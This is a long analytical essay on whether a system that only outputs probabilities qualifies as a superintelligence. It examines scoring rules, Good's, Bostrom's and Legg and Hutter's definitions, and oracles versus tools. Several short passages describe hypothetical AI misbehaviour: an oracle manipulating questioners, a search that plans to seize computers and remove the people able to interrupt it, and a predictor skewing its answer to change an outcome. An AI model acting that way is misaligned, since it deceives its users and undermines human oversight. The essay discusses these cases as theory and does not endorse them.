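# Whether a system that only predicts can be a superintelligence

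## The pure predictor and what it means to pursue a goal

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the human level, and in practice nearly always a future artificial intelligence (AI). Some definitions require a system that pursues goals and achieves them better than people could. Others require only that it perform cognitive tasks better than people, whatever its motives. Most of the machines that people worry about, such as a system that could outplan every government on Earth, would meet both kinds of definition. The difference matters for a system that knows better than anyone what will happen but does not act on that knowledge.

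A pure predictor is a system that takes in data and a question, returns a probability, and does nothing else. For example, given weather records, shipping prices and a year of newspapers, it might put the probability that the port of Rotterdam will close for a full day before March at 0.03. It doesn't choose questions, run experiments or carry out plans. The closest published design is probably the "Predictor" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It estimates how probable a statement is, given a context and a fixed body of data, and keeps no memory between queries.

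The test case is a pure predictor that forecasts more accurately than any human or group of humans on every subject where forecasts can be scored.

Narrow predictors that beat people are already common. Weather models are one example, and the stock market is another. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the market as far better than any individual at predicting short-term share prices across a wide range of companies. Hardly anyone would call the stock market a superintelligence, but either its narrowness or its lack of goals could explain why. The test case covers every subject in order to rule out narrowness and leave only the lack of goals.

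An oracle, like a pure predictor, only answers questions, but its answers need not be probabilities. Someone might ask it for a valid proof of a theorem. A pure predictor can return 0.97 for the statement that a certain forty-page argument is valid, but only once somebody has supplied the argument. An oracle has to find the argument itself, among far too many possible texts to list, and that looks much more like pursuing a goal. The difference is small, though. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that a basic language model only gives probabilities for the next word or word-fragment, and that these multiply into a probability for every whole text. A person can get essays and proofs out of such a predictor by drawing words from its forecasts one by one. Something outside the predictor has to do the drawing, and the test case includes no such part.

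No existing system predicts well enough to be the test case, since the best are only roughly level with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2026 it reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a gap well within chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

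A pure predictor takes the data it is given, so AI forecasting systems that search for their own data are not pure predictors. The leading ForecastBench system, from the company Cassi AI, writes its own sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves and filters documents before an ensemble of models produces the forecast.

### How forecasts earn a grade

It is hard to tell from one outcome whether a forecast was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain an 80 percent chance and the day stays dry, the chance may still have been 80 percent. Forecasters are therefore graded on their average score over many questions. The formula for the score, called a scoring rule, should give them nothing to gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the search for such formulas to meteorology and credits Brier,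 in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

The obvious scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the probability it assigned to whatever then happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 scores 0.8 on the eight days in ten when it rains and 0.2 on the other two, an average of 0.68. (*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which works through this example, gives 0.64 because it leaves out the dry days, but its argument still holds.) Reporting certainty of rain scores 1 on the rainy days and 0 on the dry ones, an average of 0.80.

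Under the logarithmic score the forecaster earns the natural logarithm of that probability instead. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the best possible score is zero and worse forecasts fall further below it. With a true chance of 0.8 and a reported chance p, the expected score is

0.8 × ln(p) + 0.2 × ln(1 − p).

Reporting 0.8 gives 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609), or about −0.500. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.8 × (−0.105) + 0.2 × (−2.303), or about −0.545. The average is lower because the score for 0.9 is slightly better on each wet day but much worse on each dry day.

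| Reported chance of rain (true chance 0.8) | Expected score: the probability itself | Expected score: its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.620 | −0.526 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | −0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | −0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | −0.929 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | minus infinity |

The expected score peaks at 0.8 because its slope, 0.8/p − 0.2/(1 − p), is zero only where p equals 0.8. The same calculation works for any other true chance. A rule is proper if reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report scores as well. "Honest" here means only that the forecaster reports the probability it actually arrived at. The calculation assumes that the report does not change the weather.

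Even an ideal forecaster loses 0.500 on such a question, on average, because the rain really is uncertain. Reporting 0.9 adds a further loss of about 0.045, which is due to error. This extra loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Levine explains as the average extra surprise of an observer who holds the wrong probabilities. Scores therefore mean little on their own. One forecaster is more accurate than another if it scores better on average on the same questions.

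The logarithmic score is not the only proper rule. Brier's rule penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), and it also rewards honesty: the honest report of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16, against 0.17 for reporting 0.9. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic score is the only proper rule, up to rescaling, that depends only on the probability given to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules may rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The lead in the test case should therefore be read as wide enough to show under any of the usual rules.

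A second qualification is that some forecasts can't be scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates ordinary questions (will the Democrats win the next election?) from conditional ones (if they win, how likely is a stock market crash?) and causal ones (would their winning make a crash more likely?). A conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. A causal forecast about a single election can never be scored, since nobody sees the election go both ways. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which an experimenter can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Outside such settings, we could only infer the test case's superiority on causal questions from its record on other kinds of question. That inference could be wrong. When the institute tested the AI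 systems of about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Three things called a goal

Three meanings of "goal" are mixed together in the argument that a forecaster built and graded in this way has the goal of scoring well, and that a predictor without goals is therefore a contradiction.

A system's goal can mean a standard by which people judge the system. Anything with outputs can have such a standard, including a barometer, an almanac or the stock market. A barometer works the same way whether or not anyone judges its readings.

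A system's goal can mean its training objective. Developers adjust the numbers inside a system until its average score on past data improves, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that examiners can later use the same scoring formula. Developers train a language model this way, by minimising its average logarithmic loss on human writing, which is higher when the model gave the actual text a lower probability. Unlike a grading standard, a training objective explains why the system has the internal numbers it has. But that doesn't mean the system picks its outputs to raise the score. Levine makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding its actions. He notes that the trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own aim, especially outside the setting where it was trained.

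A goal can also mean an outcome that the system itself selects outputs to bring about, and only this counts as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish is a clear case, since it picks moves based on the positions they lead to. A program that takes the same board and returns White's chance of winning might contain nearly all the same chess knowledge, but it doesn't choose its output based on what the output leads to.

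A hypothetical case separates goal pursuit from the other two. A port authority asks a system how likely it is that last week's grain shipment was contaminated, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.3. The authority destroys any shipment with a probability above 0.2. A system that answers 0.3 regardless of this policy is predicting, but one that answers 0.19 to save the grain is pursuing a goal, even though it outputs only probabilities. The test is whether the answer changes when the consequences change and the evidence stays the same, an idea that formal tests for agency make precise. By this standard, even a thermostat doesn't pursue a goal. Levine observes that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep signaling for more output as the room gets colder.

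Talking about goals is also different from having them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system that honestly predicts what agents will do and what their actions will cause from an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events. A forecaster can correctly describe a general's aims and put the chance of a dawn attack at 90 percent without wanting the attack or trying to prevent it.

A real worry is that training a system to predict might lead it to pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a capable enough system, trained to minimize prediction error, might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. They reply that training should never use the effects of the system's own forecasts as a signal. If the system learned to influence the world anyway, it would not be a pure predictor. The objection therefore challenges whether anyone could build a pure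 predictor, but it doesn't affect what to call one if someone did.

### How a definition can presuppose goal pursuit

A definition of superintelligence can shut out the test case in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

A definition of superintelligence can presuppose goal pursuit in its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a US law proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways. One covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which presupposes goal pursuit because planning and executing are goal pursuit. The other covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and contains no such language.

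A definition of superintelligence can also presuppose goals without mentioning them, through the test used to apply it. A common measure of AI systems is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a system completes about half the time. Levine gives a figure of about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. Suppose someone defined superintelligence as a time horizon of a hundred years. That definition would not mention goals, but a system that only returns probabilities would get no credit, however much it knew about software, because it finishes no software projects. Readers therefore have to check the test procedure as well as the definition to see whether goals are presupposed.

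Finally, a definition can presuppose goal pursuit in practice, when neither its wording nor its test requires goals but no system could have the listed abilities without them. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* makes this claim about superhuman forecasting. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires new theories, developing theories requires experiments, and someone halfway through building an apparatus may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. On this view, even deciding what to think about next is a small act of steering, Yudkowsky and Soares's word for choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. If that is right, only goal-pursuing systems will ever meet the definition "forecasts better than all humans", even though it doesn't mention goals.

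Questions of wording and measurement affect what counts as a superintelligence. The in-practice claim is about what can be built, so new engineering could overturn it even if the definition stayed the same. The two issues are separate, and someone could think that a pure predictor would be a superintelligence but will never be built, or that one will be built soon but won't qualify as a superintelligence.

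The choice of definition has begun to have legal consequences. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the United States and Britain. Sanders and Casar's bill would punish violations with up to twenty years in prison, and its broader clause extends to systems that developers could "easily" modify to reach the human level. If it passed, a laboratory with a superb forecaster but no agent would want to know whether the law covered its system.

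Researchers also use the word "intelligence" differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means of acting on the world) as three separate requirements for dangerous agency, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that is intelligent but not goal-directed. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book warns that building superintelligence would be lethal, use "artificial intelligence" to mean artificial prediction and steering together. A reader who misses this difference may apply the book's warning to pure predictors, or assume that agents are as safe as pure predictors.

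## Bostrom's definition and its speed, collective and quality forms

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In an endnote he calls it very similar to the definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Neither definition mentions goals, so neither excludes a system that only predicts for lacking them. But both require a broad range of abilities, which a system that only returns probabilities may not have.

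### From "all the intellectual activities" to "virtually all domains"

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which led him to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The inference works only if the definition covers design. The test case can estimate how likely a proposed engine is to overheat, but it isn't ultraintelligent because it doesn't propose engines. A machine that produced superb designs on request would pass this part of the definition even if it had no aims of its own.

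In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) pictured these machines mainly as advisers that would tackle the hardest problems of science and make political and economic suggestions, while simpler robots took orders from people. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations. But he made it a condition that the machines be properly motivated. He answered the objection that machines feel no pleasure or pain by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

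Good's 1965 paper contains a similar condition. In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good writes that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us" how to control it. Requiring docility would make little sense if the machine had no aims, so Good seems to have expected ultraintelligent machines to have them, but he didn't include aims in his definition.

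Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among the fields, along with creativity in science. He noted that the definition leaves open how the superintelligence works and whether it is conscious. He did not list goals as a requirement or as something the definition leaves open.

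He then wrote that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and in many fields they do much worse than a human brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. The same objection counts against the test case, which might give the exact probability that a joke will offend the guests at a wedding but can't tell the joke.

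Bostrom (2009) replaced the earlier word "field" with "domain" in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his 2014 book. The essay describes a general intelligence that beats the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. The book tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

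| Definition | What it compares | With whom | Over how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Intellectual activities | Any man, however clever | All |
| Bostrom, 1998 | How smart the intellect is in a field | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Performance in a cognitive domain | The best human brains | Every significant domain |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cognitive performance in a domain | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |

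The word "virtually" in Bostrom's 2014 definition leaves room for a superintelligence to lack something important. His 1998 definition listed general wisdom among the fields. In the 2014 book, he describes an organization that can invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, but gets a few of the biggest questions entirely wrong and destroys itself. He says it could still be a superintelligence. Whether the test case lacks too much to qualify depends on what counts as a domain.

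### Subjects, tasks and faculties

Bostrom doesn't say what he means by a domain, but his examples are chess and engineering. He says the chess program Deep Fritz isn't a superintelligence because it is smart only within chess. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human minds in engineering. Chess and engineering are both subjects, but they are also activities.

If domains are subjects, such as medicine, volcanoes, trade law and football, the test case meets Bostrom's definition almost by construction, since it forecasts better than any person or group on every subject that yields scorable forecasts. Some subjects yield very few, because questions such as whether a sonnet is beautiful or whether free will exists have no outcome to score a forecast against. The definition requires only "virtually all" domains, which could probably allow for these exceptions.

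A more serious difficulty is the assumption that forecasting fairly measures performance in a subject. A system that always predicted correctly which bridges would fall might understand engineering better than any engineer, but a firm that bought it would still need someone to design bridges.

If domains are tasks, the test case fails because there are more tasks it can't do than "virtually all" allows. It would do very well at tasks that end in a judgment between stated possibilities, such as diagnosing a patient from a list of diseases, spotting a forged signature or refereeing a proof. But it can't draft a contract, talk a kidnapper into surrendering or organize the evacuation of a city, and nearly all the tasks Bostrom gives most attention to are of this second kind. He singles out six in which an AI might have a "superpower": strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research,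 economic productivity and intelligence amplification, which means making itself or other systems smarter. A pure predictor does none of these, although its forecasts would greatly help somebody who did.

The domains in Bostrom's definition might also be mental faculties. In the 2009 essay he uses "intelligence" for a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The test case would have social intuition in the sense of knowing how people will react. It would also have a good deal of wisdom, if wisdom is the ability to get the important things approximately right, as the 2014 book takes it to be. Its creativity is more doubtful, since it makes nothing.

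In the 2014 book, Bostrom also lists what an AI with general intelligence would probably need at its core: a capacity to learn, an ability to deal with uncertainty, and some means of extracting useful concepts from data and combining them in reasoning. A system that outforecast everyone on everything would presumably have all of these. Planning isn't on the list, but in the previous chapter he describes machines that match people in general intelligence as able to "learn, reason, and plan". So the test case has some of the faculties, perhaps most. Whether it has virtually all of them depends on how finely one divides up the mind, and there is no standard way to do that.

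The task reading fits the texts best. Good's inference about machine design depends on it, and so does the remark about conversing with the scientific community. In 2009 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are, and he expected it to be extremely effective at making plans and at persuading and manipulating. In 2014 he was concerned with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". The phrase "of interest" also supports this reading. Bostrom says he is interested in what brings superintelligence about and what it causes, so the domains of interest are probably those in which performance changes the world.

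On this reading the test case is not a superintelligence, but its lack of goals isn't the direct reason. A system that wrote the contract, the evacuation plan and the negotiator's words whenever someone asked would come much closer to meeting the definition, which doesn't require the system to care what happened next. It may be impossible to build a system that writes superhuman plans without pursuing goals along the way, but that would be an engineering limit rather than part of the definition.

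### Intelligence as prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence more narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he kept this meaning in the book. Means–ends reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given result. The test case predicts better than any human, but it only supplies information for the planning and means–ends reasoning that someone else must do. For example, it can tell an official how likely a town is to flood with and without a new dam, but the official has to think of the dam.

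Skill at planning is different from having goals of one's own. Bostrom makes a similar point when he writes that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He builds on this in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A system that plans on request might therefore have only the goals its users give it. A navigation program, for example, plans a route to whichever city the driver enters. It still chooses its output for the outcome that output would bring about, which a pure predictor doesn't do. Planning is the one place where the wording of Bostrom's definitions brings in goal pursuit, if only in a thin sense.

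Both times Bostrom uses the narrower meaning, he introduces it as what he means "here", in a discussion of what intelligent agents would want, so it should not be treated as his considered definition. In 2012 he explained that this concept is the most relevant one for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He also added in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". This leaves some room for weak planners, but it is a stretch to read it as including a system that makes no plans.

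One critic argues that Bostrom's book conflates three conceptions of intelligence. Sometimes intelligence is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people perform. Elsewhere it is a single quantity, like IQ, that a system can have more or less of. In the chapter on motivation, it is skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. The critic argues that Bostrom needs a different conception at each stage of his argument. His model of rapid self-improvement assumes that intelligence can contribute to its own growth in a way that only a single quantity can. Only the broad ability includes the diverse skills a machine would need to take control. And a highly intelligent machine that makes paperclips forever is plausible only if its intelligence is of the third, narrower kind, since a machine that could also reflect on the meaning of life might change its goal.

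This charge may weaken the argument about danger less than the critic thinks. Several abilities could improve together, so self-improvement may not need a single quantity, and people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have sometimes had appalling aims. But the charge matters a great deal for the test case, because the three conceptions give different verdicts on it. The test case lacks the broad ability to do human tasks. It would probably score extremely well on an IQ test, where most questions have a short list of possible answers and it could put a probability on each. It has one of the three skills in the narrow conception. The book gives no rule for choosing between these verdicts.

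### Oracles and tools

The book's chapter on four types of AI discusses systems much like the test case. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts in the world under an open-ended mandate. A tool is a system not designed to show goal-directed behavior. Unless he says otherwise, Bostrom uses "oracle" only for question-answering systems that are superintelligent across domains. His variations include oracles that can answer only yes, no or undecided, and oracles that can give only probabilities.

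This is the best textual evidence for admitting the test case, because Bostrom evidently sees no contradiction in a superintelligence that outputs only a probability. He even mentions an advantage of restricting a system to yes/no questions. Such a system needs no measure of how informative or useful an answer is, whereas one that answers open-ended questions has to rank many possible truthful answers.

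Bostrom's oracles are weaker evidence than they appear, because they start out as general superintelligences that their designers then restrain. The designers would give the oracle a simple final goal, such as truthful and non-manipulative answers, and limit it to a fixed body of information and a fixed number of computing steps. Bostrom warns against giving it the goal of maximum accuracy over all the questions people will ever ask it, since it would then have a reason to manipulate them into asking easier ones. He suggests instead that it answer one question and shut down. A system that needs such precautions is already able to plan, and restricting its answers to yes or no wouldn't remove that ability. The definition of a pure predictor doesn't specify whether the system can plan.

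How much a restriction on output limits a system is also less clear than the task reading suggests. Suppose someone wants a battery design from an oracle that answers only yes or no. Any design can be written as a string of zeros and ones, so the questioner can ask whether any working design a million digits long begins with a zero. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether one begins with two zeros. If the answer is no, the first digit must be a one. As long as a working design of that length exists, each answer determines one digit, so a million questions give the complete design.

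The questioner in this procedure needs patience but no engineering skill, so the ability to design batteries seems to lie in the oracle. The method would be less reliable with the test case, which is superior only at forecasts that people can score. To confirm that no working design begins a certain way, people would have to rule out every design that begins that way. The method also wouldn't help with a task such as persuasion, because the other person won't wait for a million questions.

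Bostrom says that oracles with superintelligence in extremely limited domains already exist, such as the pocket calculator. He calls these systems tools rather than agents. He also imagines a mathematics oracle that could instantly solve almost any formal problem that would take the world's mathematicians a century. Superintelligence within a domain therefore requires no goals. When superhuman performance is limited to one domain, Bostrom states the restriction. By that convention the test case is a "forecasting superintelligence", and the only disagreement is over whether it also counts as a superintelligence without the qualifier.

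Bostrom then asks whether a general intelligence could exist without being an agent. He notes that a spreadsheet program has no hidden subroutine that wants to take over the world. If his definition of superintelligence had required agency, it would have ruled out a superintelligent tool, and he would not have needed the engineering argument he gives.

Bostrom uses the spam filter, in effect a small pure predictor, to show how tools become more capable. A simple filter adjusts the weight of features that a programmer chose. A better one discovers its own features, and a still better one reasons about what the messages mean. None of these is dangerous. He argues that the trouble starts when search methods become powerful and general, because a search can return something that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to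 design an oscillator without a capacitor, a component that had seemed indispensable. The algorithm turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

A system running a sophisticated search may also have to decide what to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. The best plan might then begin with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt the search. At this point, Bostrom says, the machine may begin to seem less like a tool and more like an agent. He hedges these claims with "may" and "might", and the argument is most persuasive for systems that have to search an enormous space of possible solutions. A predictor asked to assess a single statement has a smaller search to manage, though still not a trivial one if the statement is hard.

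### A faster mind, many minds, a better mind

Bostrom finds his general definition "still quite vague" and divides superintelligence into three forms, speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares these to a baker getting better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The notes treat the difference between goal-directed and reflexive systems separately. That seems right, but a system without goals can meet some of the three definitions more easily than others.

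A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. The standard example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

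The test case clearly fails this definition, which requires a system to do "all" that a human intellect can do, not "virtually all". Human intellects plan, invent questions and change their minds about what to work on. A pure predictor that answered a billion questions a second would be fast, but it would not be doing a thesis writer's work. The emulation would probably also have goals, since Bostrom expects that it might inherit the motives of the person whose brain it copies. But the definition covers only what a system can do, so the missing abilities are enough to exclude the test case.

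By Bostrom's definition, a collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance "across many very general domains" vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. He counts firms, gossip networks, countries and humankind as a whole among existing collective intelligences, so outperforming individual people isn't enough. His examples of improvements that would fall far short include a 50 percent rise in world population and an algorithm that better predicts how users will rate books and films.

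A prediction market is the closest example in this category to the test case. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents is roughly a forecast of 30 percent. A group can forecast better than any of its members if some of them guess too high and others too low. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected logarithmic score of −0.592, and one who says 0.9 scores −0.545. Their average forecast, 0.75, scores −0.507, which is better than both.

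Suppose a market did this on every subject, far better than any existing market, agency or research community. It would contain many intellects and would outforecast every current cognitive system. Whether it performed well in "many very general domains" would again depend on whether those are subjects or tasks. The traders want to make money, but the market as a whole has no goal that its prices are set to achieve, and this would not count against it.

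The definition doesn't require a common purpose in other cases either. Bostrom's main illustration is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is a genius as great as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilization as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence, even though it needn't be pursuing anything.

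A market of this kind is probably not a pure predictor, however. The market as a whole can forecast without goals of its own, but its traders have many goals, and they choose what to investigate, commission surveys and perhaps run experiments. If the traders are part of the system, it does far more than take in data and return probabilities. If the system is only the mechanism that turns orders into prices, it no longer consists of smaller intellects and so can't be a collective superintelligence.

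Adding members may also improve a collective system only so far. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader objected that there are far more composers today than in the eighteenth century but not a thousand Mozarts, and argued that scientific communities can't absorb most of what their members produce. The objection is about recognition as much as talent, and others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries. Markets probably have a similar limit, since a million extra traders who all read the same newspapers would add little to the forecasts.

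In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, partly because they were not intellects. But his 2014 definition of the collective form uses the word "system", and a civilization can qualify. The broader wording makes it easier to call something a superintelligence when it has no single mind and no single set of aims.

The test case comes closest to quality superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the concept is murky and explains it by comparison. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, but they lack complex language and can do little abstract reasoning. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

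He also points to people with a specific deficit, such as congenital amusia, which leaves them unable to recognize simple tunes though their minds otherwise work normally. If ordinary people have talents that some individuals lack, there could be talents that no human has had. The test case might have one. Suppose it reads ten years of shipping records and local newspapers and correctly gives a certain bank a 99 percent chance of failing, while the best human forecasters find no useful evidence in the same records and give 50 percent. It might be detecting a pattern that people cannot perceive, just as someone with amusia cannot recognize a tune.

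Accuracy alone wouldn't prove that this was a difference in quality, because the system in the test case might just be reading more, faster. One could check by imagining human forecasters with the same records and a thousand years to study them. The system's advantage is one of speed if they would eventually reach 99 percent, and one of quality only if they never would.

The size of the advantage depends on the world as well as the system. When the true chance is 99 percent, the expected logarithmic score is −0.693 for the human forecasters and −0.056 for the test case, a very large gap. But when the true chance of rain is 80 percent, a human who says 70 percent is already within 0.03 of the best possible score. If most of what people fail to predict is close to random, the test case could be the best forecaster possible and still not look "vastly" smarter. It would look vastly smarter only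 in a world with a lot of structure that humans miss.

Even then, a vast lead in forecasting may not make the whole system vastly smarter. Bostrom lists toolmaking and long-term planning, along with language and abstract reasoning, among the abilities that set people above other animals. A system that only predicts would resemble a patient with one astonishing gift and no ability to plan. Most people would hesitate to call such a patient smarter than everyone else without saying at what. But the definition of the quality form doesn't say that a system must be smarter at everything, so someone who cared mainly about depth of understanding could fairly apply it to this one.

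### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct reach, which is roughly what they can accomplish with the abilities they already have. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, and the collective form helps with work that divides into separate parts. A quality superintelligence might solve problems that neither of the others could. Bostrom notes that one solitary genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce its equal.

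A system's indirect reach also includes whatever it could do after first building something more capable. Bostrom concludes that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. He puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people will eventually create some form of superintelligence. The main difference is that an existing superintelligence could create the other forms sooner than people could.

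The test case has no indirect reach of its own, because it develops no technology however long it runs. If every superintelligence can in time create the other forms, the test case is not a superintelligence of any form. But Bostrom presents that ability as a consequence of the three definitions, not as part of them. A defender of the test case could reply that Bostrom was thinking of systems that build things and overlooked one that doesn't.

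People could use the predictor to help them build things. Researchers might describe a thousand designs for a new AI system, ask the predictor how likely each is to outperform the current best, and build the one it rates highest. Together, the researchers and the predictor would have indirect reach. But Bostrom counts unaided humanity among the systems with indirect reach, so the researchers already had it, and the pair's having it doesn't show whether the predictor has it alone. The predictor would speed up the researchers' work, perhaps greatly, as better telescopes speed up astronomy.

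Bostrom likewise attributes an oracle's power to whoever asks it questions. He writes that an oracle could give "a decisive strategic advantage to its operator", meaning a lead large enough for complete domination. A speed superintelligence left alone with a laboratory for a century might well build a quality superintelligence, but the test case would produce no forecasts in that time because nobody would ask for any.

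## Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as achieving goals

Bostrom's definitions don't specify what counts as a domain or how much each domain matters. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to settle both with a formula. They wanted a measure that would apply to any system, and their examples include humans, dogs, flies, chatbots and "prediction algorithms", so they meant it to cover pure predictors. The formula measures intelligence in general and sets no threshold for superintelligence, but a superintelligence would presumably score far above any human.

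Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, such as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". They concluded that an intelligent individual interacts with an environment, succeeds at something there, and adapts to what it could not know in advance. In their summary, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it has the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This summary mentions goals, but it is less clear that their formula requires the system to have any.

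### From agent and environment to a single number

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action from a finite list. The agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter say that the rule could be an algorithm that prints the digits of the square root of e, or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The digit-printing program has no goals, but it counts as an agent because it has outputs. The environment, written μ, is also a rule, which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

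The definition includes a reward because a tester can't explain a task to every system in words. Dog trainers use food for the same reason. The environment determines what earns reward, so one environment might reward winning at chess and another getting out of a maze. This makes the goal part of the environment, and the formula doesn't measure whether the agent has adopted it.

An agent's value in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to about 900. The usual solution is to shrink rewards by a constant factor for each cycle of delay.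 With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to look more than about twenty cycles ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V is then a number between 0 and 1, and the environment determines how much early rewards matter.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter include only environments that a computer could simulate, and they give simpler ones more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each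 additional bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Because simpler environments get more weight, agents that prefer answers like 10 score higher on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a measure of performance in decision making and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

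The Legg-Hutter score is the weighted sum over all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

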